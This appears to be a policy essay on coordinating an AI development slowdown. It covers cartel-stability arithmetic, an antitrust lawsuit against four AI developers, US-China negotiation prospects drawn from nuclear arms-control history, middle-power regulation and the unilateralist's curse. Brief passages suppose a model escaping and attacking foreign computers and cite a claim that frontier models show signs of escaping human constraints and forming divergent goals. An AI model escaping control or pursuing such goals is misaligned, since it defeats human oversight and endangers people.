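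The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow down on the day he made it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Living near each other had little to do with this, since the executives answered one another in public and DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

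The small number of companies matters more, because it affects whether they would keep a promise. Economists explain this with a calculation first applied to cartels. Suppose a slowdown is worth V a year to n companies, which share it equally, for example because they spend less on computing and have fewer accidents. A company that secretly breaks the agreement takes all of V for a year, after which cooperation ends and nobody gets anything. If companies value each year's income at δ times the previous year's, they keep the agreement when

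(V/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ V, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

An agreement between two companies requires a δ of at least 0.5, and one among six requires at least 0.83. Faster detection also makes an agreement easier to sustain. If the yearly δ is 0.7, six companies cannot sustain an agreement when breaches take a year to discover. If evaluators discover breaches within three months, δ over that period is 0.7 to the power of ¼, or about 0.91, and the agreement holds.

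Embedded evaluators could therefore make a slowdown much more credible. They could tell rivals only whether a company had kept its precautions, and not how capable its models were, because knowing each other's capabilities makes a close race more dangerous. But the calculation assumes that rivals can punish a company that cheats later, which they couldn't do if a few months of secret progress were enough to win outright.

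### The lawsuit against four developers

Companies would also find it easier to fix prices if there were few of them and they could catch cheats quickly. Agreements between competitors are therefore suspect under American antitrust law, including ones that the competitors describe as serving the public.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They date most of the coordination to 12 September but say it began to take shape months earlier, citing the July statement.

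The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They oppose replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that private, self-serving agreements between powerful companies would themselves let AI get out of control.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually want evidence of a shared commitment, not just similar behaviour. Four executives who say slowing down is a good idea have not necessarily promised each other that they will. Altman's offer to match Anthropic on evaluators comes closer to a commitment, but it concerns inspections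 and does not limit what OpenAI sells. The plaintiffs would also have to show harm, which is difficult so soon after the statements.

A weak lawsuit can still discourage cooperation. Executives now know that lawyers will search their remarks for signs of an agreement, so they have a reason to say less to each other.

### Amodei's waiver and the answers to it

Amodei had expected legal trouble. He asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them with a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

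The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. OpenAI can let evaluators in without anyone's permission. An agreement between companies on how fast to train new models is much riskier legally, because they would be agreeing to limit what they offer customers.

Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety rules while seeking exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the companies were seeking a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors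 out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Critics of the administration shared the suspicion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. Karpf agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company has the most to protect.

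Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on what it limits. A cap on model capability would hurt them, because everyone else could catch up. A limit on each company's rate of progress would tend to preserve the current order. In his September essay, Amodei proposes limiting the rate and says coordination would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that his proposal would protect the leaders, even if his fears are sincere.

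### What antitrust specialists recommended

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of specialists whether companies that agree to slow new capabilities for safety need special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One said industries have a long history of adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. A third, who also rejected an exemption, wanted the government to regulate frontier AI in advance. At least one was open to an exemption.

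The panel disagreed about how far existing law would allow a slowdown. Some thought courts could assess one under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. One doubted that safety could count as a benefit and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. AI companies that defended a slowdown by saying competition made them reckless would be making much the same argument.

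Several of the specialists suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would reassure companies about a challenge from the department, but it would not prevent private lawsuits like the one the four subscribers brought, which an exemption could do. The agencies could also address AI in their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they last issued in 2000 and were revising in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

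The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*) thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an antitrust waiver suggests. Warning each other about an attack or publishing a test for dangerous behaviour does little to limit competition. Requiring every company to pass a common test before release is legally riskier, and agreeing on release dates or the size of training runs is riskier still. The measures most likely to slow a race are also the most likely to be illegal.

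Being neighbours helps companies least with those measures. It makes informal conversation easy, but antitrust lawyers would advise against reaching a private understanding over dinner. A company seeking a business review letter has to submit a written plan to the government, which it can do from any city.

Legislation would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require audits and embedded evaluators, control the pace of frontier development and limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Such a law could bind an American developer that refused to join a voluntary slowdown, but not a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou.

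## Whether two host states can reach an agreement

The United States and China would have to agree on a limit, or at least pass matching laws, to slow AI development in both countries. Optimists point out that no other country would need to take part, because nearly every frontier developer is under the jurisdiction of one of the two.

### Why two might be enough

Every party to a negotiation has to prefer the deal to no deal, so each additional party is another that can hold out for concessions. Two states also have only one relationship to manage, compared with fifteen among six states. As with companies that agree to slow down, two states are less tempted to cheat than six because each keeps a larger share of the agreement's benefits.

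Verification would also be simpler, because most of the companies inspectors would want to visit are in a few cities, and each government already has authority over its own companies.

A deal between two states also lasts longer if no third state can undermine it. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. China, which had not signed the treaty, built many such missiles. When the United States left the treaty in 2019, it mainly blamed Russian violations, but President Trump also complained that China was free to build missiles the treaty denied the United States. Outsiders are less of a threat to an AI agreement for now, because no third country produces nearly as many notable models as the United States or China.

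### Why two might be too few

States often care about how much a rival gains from a deal as well as what they gain themselves. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this in 1988 as

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what a state gains from an agreement, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the gap between the two gains. The state accepts the agreement only if U is above zero.

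Suppose an agreement to limit frontier AI prevents accidents, which is worth 10 to each side, but also shifts the balance between them. The last row of the table shows a different kind of deal, in which the two states limit everyone else. All the numbers are invented.

| Agreement | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a lead worth 6 | 4 | 16 | The leader, if its k is above 0.33 |
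| Makes the same lead permanent | 16 | 4 | The follower, if its k is above 0.33 |
| Removes a lead worth 1 | 9 | 11 | The leader, if its k is above 4.5 |
| Keeps the technology from other states | 5 | 5 | Neither |

In the first two rows, an agreement would leave both states better off, yet one refuses even if it cares much less about the gap between them than about its own gain. Near equals reach agreement more easily because they have a smaller lead to argue over. They agree most easily on restraining others.

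The political scientist Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that worries about a partner's gains block cooperation most when there are only two states. With more states, two that cooperate can both gain on the rest, and one that refuses may fall behind. Having only two parties simplifies the bargaining but makes each more worried about what the other gains.

In an agreement between two states, neither can outvote the other. If one member of a treaty with many members stops complying, the others can condemn it, punish it and keep the treaty going. An agreement between China and the United States would end if either walked out.

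Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a current deadlock in which neither the United States nor China can accept enforceable limits. The United States has many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to secret model weights and training methods. Both governments hope superintelligence would give them an advantage no rival could match, and fear that the other will build it first.

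American law cannot restrain a Chinese developer, so the United States would have something to gain from a treaty if its government feared a Chinese AI accident more than it valued its lead in AI. China objects to one kind of inspection, and counting chips would reveal much less than reading model weights. American developers would not welcome Chinese inspectors either.

Chatham House thinks durable rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. The Cold War offers some support, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. But that crisis ended without a nuclear explosion, whereas an AI accident serious enough to change minds might do damage that no later agreement could repair.

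### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and have a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. No country could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules.

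The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy the bombs before discussing controls. Neither side changed its position. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, and Soviet scientists were already working on their own bomb. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics, according to Hatz's review of research on the nuclear analogy. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, put more weight on the plan's terms. They conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

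In Grieco's formula, this case corresponds to the second row of the table. If the plan had failed halfway, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb, and the Soviets would have lost years of work. Concentrated expertise made this problem worse, because an American promise to hand over the weapons could not have assured the Soviet Union that the knowledge of how to make them would also be gone.

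The Americans may also have offered less than they could have. Some policymakers believed the monopoly would last indefinitely (Vermeer 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*), but it lasted only four years. A state that overestimates its lead will ask too much in exchange for it, and will have less to trade by the time it recognizes the mistake.

Still, the Baruch Plan is a single case. Stalin badly wanted a bomb and might have rejected any terms, so the plan's failure does not show that a fairer offer would have worked. But it suggests that Beijing would reject an American proposal that limited training in both countries while leaving the chip controls in place.

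### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the early 1960s four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but neither wanted nuclear weapons to spread. In 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature the next year. States that had already tested a bomb promised not to help others get one. The rest promised not to acquire one and to let inspectors check their nuclear facilities. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament.

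Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the United States and the Soviet Union could reach an agreement on nuclear weapons only once each could devastate the other and both saw a benefit in limiting the weapons' spread. Their arsenals did not have to be equal. In 1968 the Soviet Union had only about a third as many warheads as the United States, but that was far more than it needed to destroy American cities.

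The treaty has worked fairly well. Vermeer counts only ten states that have ever built nuclear weapons, although dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, gave them up. Other things helped, particularly American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have wanted bombs of their own.

But the treaty is a very incomplete model for governing two AI powers, because it restrained everyone except the two states in the arms race. The Soviet arsenal roughly quadrupled over the next two decades. A closer model is the pair of agreements the superpowers signed in 1972, four years after the treaty. These limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers on each side. Both superpowers were vulnerable, and each could count the other's launchers by satellite.

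Whether the United States and China today resemble the powers of 1946 or those of 1968 depends on the measure. Their shares of elite researchers are close, but the United States is well ahead in chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A ceiling on the size of training runs would therefore reduce America's advantage, while an agreement that each side should grow its computing power by the same percentage would preserve it. Each government will probably prefer the agreement that favours it.

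Mutual vulnerability is harder to find. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have argued that each power could sabotage the other's data centres, and that this threat could deter both from rushing to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. But a government may not know whether its sabotage would work until it tries, whereas a missile's effects are obvious to everyone. Both states may also be vulnerable to an AI system that neither can control, but this would give them a common interest only if both believed they were at risk.

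Even a successful agreement has to be maintained. In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) argues that the whole nonproliferation system depended on cooperation between the superpowers, and that their growing rivalry is now eroding it.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Hatz collects critics' objections to the nuclear analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, so limiting it would do far more economic harm. AI is digital and hard to detect. Private companies do most AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. AI also changes quickly and unpredictably. Countries disagree about how dangerous it is, while diplomats in 1946 already knew that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city.

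Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in that a state either has one or doesn't, and a test proves that it does. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could therefore define a nuclear power as a state that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. As AI Frontiers points out, the strategic value of AI rises continuously. Negotiators could set a threshold, as California did at 10²⁶ training operations, but as algorithms improved, models trained with the same amount of computation would become more capable.

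When there are only two host states, each can pass laws that bind its own companies, so private ownership is less of an obstacle to an agreement than it looks. But private ownership also gives those companies a chance to lobby against a treaty before it is signed and to weaken the law that implements it.

Vermeer turns the objections into conditions, suggesting that a nuclear-style regime might suit AI that poses serious and widespread risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Training at the frontier meets the resource and monitoring conditions fairly well, but running a downloaded model may meet neither. The nuclear analogy is therefore most useful for the part of AI where expertise and computing power are concentrated.

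### When rivals share safety technology

Two states that cannot agree on limits may still want each other's technology to be safe. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studied the circumstances in which the United States helped rivals secure their nuclear weapons and materials. His best-known example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from setting off a weapon without authorisation.

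In the early 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union about these locks. The basic idea was simple enough that Soviet engineers could build their own version from a general description. When China asked for help with them in the 1990s, the United States refused. By then the locks were much more sophisticated and so closely fitted into the weapon's design that explaining them properly might have revealed how American warheads worked. American and Russian laboratories did cooperate that decade on complicated systems for guarding nuclear material, after their scientists had begun working together and come to trust each other.

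According to Hatz's summary, Ding concludes that whether rivals can share a technology depends on how complex it is and how much they trust each other. They can pass on a simple technology by describing it, but a complex one also depends on tacit knowledge, so experts from both countries have to work side by side and risk exposing their secrets. Concentrated expertise helps a little because few people would need to meet, but those people also have the most valuable secrets.

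Some AI safety knowledge is easy to share, such as advice on securing model weights, but explaining a test for deception may reveal how the developer trained the model. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical help and focus on risk management procedures or incident reporting.

RAND draws a second lesson from the locks, that experts who have dealt with each other for years make later cooperation possible. Such contacts are easily lost. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since ended the official work, according to NTI (2026), an American group that works on nuclear risks. NTI met Chinese experts there in July to keep an unofficial conversation going.

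### Three kinds of agreement

In 2024 Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager compared possible forms of international agreement on advanced AI. Concentrated expertise helps some of these forms much more than others.

One possible agreement combines nonproliferation with norms of use. A few states would have the most advanced AI, share its benefits with the rest and accept rules about how they may use it. Hatz notes that this "NPT+" depends less on intrusive monitoring. It is also the form of agreement that concentration helps most, since the two states that would keep the technology already have most of the experts. Neither would have to let the other into its laboratories. Both would gain an advantage over other states, which might object for that reason. The main practical obstacle is that developers, particularly Chinese ones, publish the weights of powerful models. China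 would have to give up a policy that wins it customers and influence abroad. The two host states would also still be free to race each other, so the agreement would do least to reduce the danger from that race.

A second form of agreement is a set of restrictions that each side can verify, such as limits on the size of training runs. Concentration reduces the number of places to inspect, though that number depends more on where the chips are than on where the researchers live. But it also makes neutral inspectors scarce. The International Atomic Energy Agency can recruit nuclear engineers from dozens of countries with civilian reactors, whereas most people who could tell whether a frontier AI developer was hiding something have worked for its competitors, in one of the two countries that the agreement would restrain. Inspectors with the skill to recognise a forbidden training method could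 also copy it for their own country.

The rivals could reduce this problem by designing inspections that need less judgement. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar. They worked together on methods of nuclear verification despite their intense rivalry, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, thinks verification for AI could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if it focuses on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

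The most ambitious form of agreement is an international monopoly, in which states would leave all the most dangerous development to a single body. This revives the idea behind the Baruch Plan. Concentration makes it practical in one sense, since one organisation could employ a large share of the people who know how to train frontier models. But it also makes the sacrifice very uneven, because two countries would surrender an industry that the others never had. A state that wanted to resume its own development could also call its citizens home, and they would bring their knowledge with them, as British scientists did when they returned from Los Alamos and helped to build a British bomb. Emery-Xu and his co-authors acknowledge that a monopoly would take a great deal of sovereignty from states and has no modern precedent, but argue that emerging technologies may require something of that scope.

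### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Biden administration held one official meeting on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The next opportunity for an agreement came in May 2026, when the United States and China agreed at President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives Beijing as much reason to say little as it gives Washington to attend. The official summaries of the summit did not explicitly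 mention the competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In early June the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

Chinese and American officials held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two versions they published are nearly identical, except that the American one says "super intelligence" throughout and the Chinese one says "AI" (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Trump said during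 the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)), which is the leader's refusal described in the first row of the table.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Six days later the Commerce Department announced its new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. They took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

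After that meeting Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation. This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither side can easily check whether a person makes the decision or just approves what a machine suggests. The two sides also give up little by promising this, since few generals want to hand a major operation to software. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's more general view that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military AI.

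The incident channel could matter more, because it would be useful even to governments that distrust each other. If an American model escaped and began attacking Chinese computers, a quick warning might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack by Washington. But the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). A warning might also go unanswered. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. And a government can only pass on what its developers tell it, which under current American law may be very little about unreleased models.

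The clearest sign that both sides may come to feel vulnerable to the same danger appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, they could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival, and that no country can manage such risks alone. Two months earlier, Amodei gave similar reasons for his proposed slowdown.

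Qing Yuan's essay, though not a negotiating position, puts much of the blame for poor cooperation on the United States without naming it. Qing Yuan complains that "individual countries" keep imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and argues that this has worn away trust between the great powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI or assess risks jointly. Bessent, by contrast, considers America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. Each government can therefore believe in the danger and still see the other's policies as the main obstacle to reducing it.

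A companion article on *Qiushi*'s website recommends building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This resembles what Ding found about Russian and American laboratories, which worked together before they shared anything difficult. It would be slow, however, and the engineers it would be most useful to introduce to each other do not work on disaster relief. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle a tariff truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they left Shenzhen with the dispute over AI chips unresolved.

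## States that host no frontier developer, and proposals to spread expertise

An agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly every frontier developer, but other governments would have to accept terms they did not help write. Their citizens face many of the same risks. For instance, a developer's choice of training data and safety training largely determines whether a model can produce sexual images of children, and people can make those images wherever the model is available.

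### What other governments miss

Governments far from the developers tend to learn about new dangers late. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computers, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the first list included no company or government outside the United States, and that Washington intervened when Anthropic wanted to expand it. By late May a few American firms had a two-month head start. A hospital in Nairobi might have had the same weaknesses as one in Chicago, but nobody in Kenya could use the model to look for them.

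Access can also end suddenly. According to Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, the Trump administration later used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, and this effectively cut off global access to another model, Claude Fable 5.

A government that gets a warning still needs people who understand it. Britain can recruit them from Google DeepMind in London, but most countries have no such employer. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how companies in richer countries attract researchers with higher pay and better equipment. "Global Majority" here means countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically marginalised. When engineers leave Lagos for San Francisco, Nigeria has fewer people who could regulate AI or start companies.

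These countries also have little say in international rules. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the first binding treaty on AI. Five Latin American states helped negotiate it, but Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Governments without a frontier developer have still written many AI rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. The paper uses "middle power" for any influential jurisdiction without a frontier developer, although the term usually means an advanced economy other than the United States and China. It includes Britain, even though DeepMind has its headquarters there.

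In June and July 2026 the researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on assessing severe risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used AI to find and classify many of the provisions, checked each one against the original text, and asked outside experts to review the results for each jurisdiction. When they found nothing on one of these subjects after a full search, they recorded that too.

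They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions cover at least three of the four subjects. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of the binding ones. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Very few of these rules apply to the companies that build the models. Of the 136 provisions on testing, six are in binding law, and only two of those require a developer to test its model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's 2025 Framework Act, although the survey's abstract mentions only the EU. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report a serious incident. Most of the other provisions concern organisations that governments already supervise, such as banks, online platforms and government suppliers.

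Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the models companies choose to submit, and it cannot make a company fix a model. Schwab and colleagues think governments could solve this problem on their own by giving their existing bodies more power.

The bans barely address some of the gravest dangers. Of the 127 prohibitions surveyed, one deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none with offensive hacking, though the survey left out defence and national security law, which may contain such rules. Ninety of the prohibitions concern how people use AI, and only 24 concern what a system can do. A regulator can test for a forbidden ability before release, but can usually punish a forbidden use only after it happens.

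Legal texts also may not show how much pressure a government applies in practice. Japan has no binding law in the sample, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The EU scores high partly because the researchers drew some of their categories from EU law.

The most demanding proposals outside the EU come from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, whose bills would impose binding duties on developers. Jurisdictions with larger AI industries tend to prefer voluntary rules. This might mean governments are more willing to regulate when they have no industry to protect, which would fit the behaviour of the two host states. But none of the four bills has passed, and a strict bill has few consequences for a government until it becomes law. Schwab and colleagues treat the pattern as a subject for further research.

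### Can these states influence developers?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers cannot steer AI development in the United States and should stop trying. He expects that if a European rule became truly burdensome, developers would ask the American government to pressure the EU. He says foreign technology rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention, which is no longer the case. He also thinks that safety advocates who ask a country to spend its influence on a global cause lose credibility with its government. He would rather advocates helped the country resist AI-enabled crime and cope with lost jobs.

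Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these governments already do roughly what Leicht recommends, since their rules mainly cover how people use AI. They also think these governments could have more influence than Leicht expects. If several large economies set the same conditions for the AI their governments buy, developers anywhere would have a reason to meet them. A country that collects reports of AI accidents could share them with the EU's AI Office, which can demand answers from developers.

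The evidence so far doesn't settle this. European enforcement began on time in August 2026, but Leicht's prediction is about rules that heavily burden a developer. His argument is also weaker for rules that mainly produce information, because a company has less reason to ask Washington for help over a test report than over a blocked release.

Middle powers might also be useful to the host states. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) suggests that technologically capable middle powers could gain influence by verifying commitments when the United States and China can't check each other. Each side might accept inspectors from Seoul or Zurich more readily than inspectors from its rival. Finding enough qualified people outside the two host states would still be hard.

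Leicht's advice suits some countries better than others. In an online forum response, Oladimeji objects that Leicht is essentially writing about places such as Canada, the EU and Britain, which have working institutions and enough economic weight for frontier developers to notice them. A country without these would have to build them before it could follow Leicht's advice.

### A plan for a joint developer

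Some writers want these states to build their own frontier models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and computing facilities but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI.

They argue that these countries now have two bad options. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can raise prices, copy their data or cut them off. If they avoid those models, they may fall behind economically and militarily. Open-weight models help a little, but their developers may stop publishing the best ones. The access limits Leicht describes came months after the blueprint and support its warning about dependence.

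The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same whether ten million people use it or a billion, although the cost of running it rises with the number of users. Ten countries that trained one model together would each pay about a tenth of what they would pay alone. The partnership would share costs and licences among its members and have a few main research centres, because researchers need enough expert colleagues nearby. It would aim for reliable AI instead of trying to match the largest companies' spending.

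Money is still a serious obstacle. The blueprint projects that the hardware for a single leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. It puts the EU's commitments to AI computing at more than €20 billion, roughly enough for one such cluster. The authors accept that members would have to invest much more, and expect clever research choices to make up part of the gap, as DeepSeek's did. But a shortage of computing power is probably a greater handicap now that AI agents do more of the research. The partnership would also depend on American companies for most of its chips.

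Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also warns against dependence but concludes that middle powers cannot match the leaders across the whole industry and should not try to be self-sufficient. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Ball think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht opposes separate national efforts because he expects them to need protection from foreign competition, which would leave local firms with worse tools. He is more sympathetic to a joint project. Reed's June 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, describes him as wanting middle powers to build frontier models together but thinking they probably won't.

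### Do 87 of the top 100 researchers come from elsewhere?

As evidence that the partnership could find staff, the blueprint states that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This seems hard to reconcile with the fact that those two countries employ about three quarters of elite researchers in the field.

Both can be true because the 87 include anyone who was born or works outside the United States and China. An Indian at Stanford counts, and so does an American in London. The other 13 were born in one of the two countries and work in one of them. Even if 80 of the 100 worked in those countries, the total would still be 87 if 67 of the 80 were born elsewhere. The blueprint does not give the number who work in each place, so the figure is very weak evidence of where the experts are now.

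Abecassis and colleagues took the list from the Google Scholar profiles of researchers who had tagged themselves "machine learning". Google's services are blocked in mainland China, so Chinese researchers are probably under-represented. Citations also build up over decades, which favours older scientists over the engineers who train today's models.

Of the 10,280 NeurIPS authors Carnegie China traced, about 6,560 took their first degree in the United States or China and work in one of those two countries. If "origin" means the country of a researcher's first degree, the other 36% would pass the blueprint's test, which is still a large group but far from 87%.

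Many people in either group would not be available to the partnership. Some come from countries that would be unlikely to join, such as Russia or Iran. Others would have to leave the Californian cluster. They would lose less if they moved together, which is a good argument for the blueprint's large research centres. The blueprint also relies on researchers' unease about how private companies develop AI. That unease may well be real, but the blueprint offers no evidence on how many researchers would move.

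### The unilateralist's curse

Leicht reports that some safety advocates have hesitated to support frontier development in Europe because it might add another competitor to the race. He considers this a bad reason. But a new developer could add to the danger even without a race.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for the world, and any one of whom can take some step alone. One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the design, and all of them kept it secret. Then staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good. An AI developer could make a similar choice about publishing the weights of a powerful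 model.

In their mathematical model, the step has a true value V, which is negative if it would do harm. Each member estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. The most optimistic member therefore decides for everyone, and a larger group is likely to contain someone more optimistic. If p is the chance that one member wrongly judges a harmful step to be good, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N members takes it is

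P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then p is about 16%, and a group of four takes the harmful step about half the time.

The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently of each other. That is unlikely for companies that read the same research, run similar tests and hire each other's staff, so the table also shows what happens if developers share a single judgement half the time, or always. The p of 5% is illustrative, because nobody has measured it for AI developers.

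| Developers | Independent judgements | One shared judgement half the time | Always one shared judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 6 | 26% | 16% | 5% |
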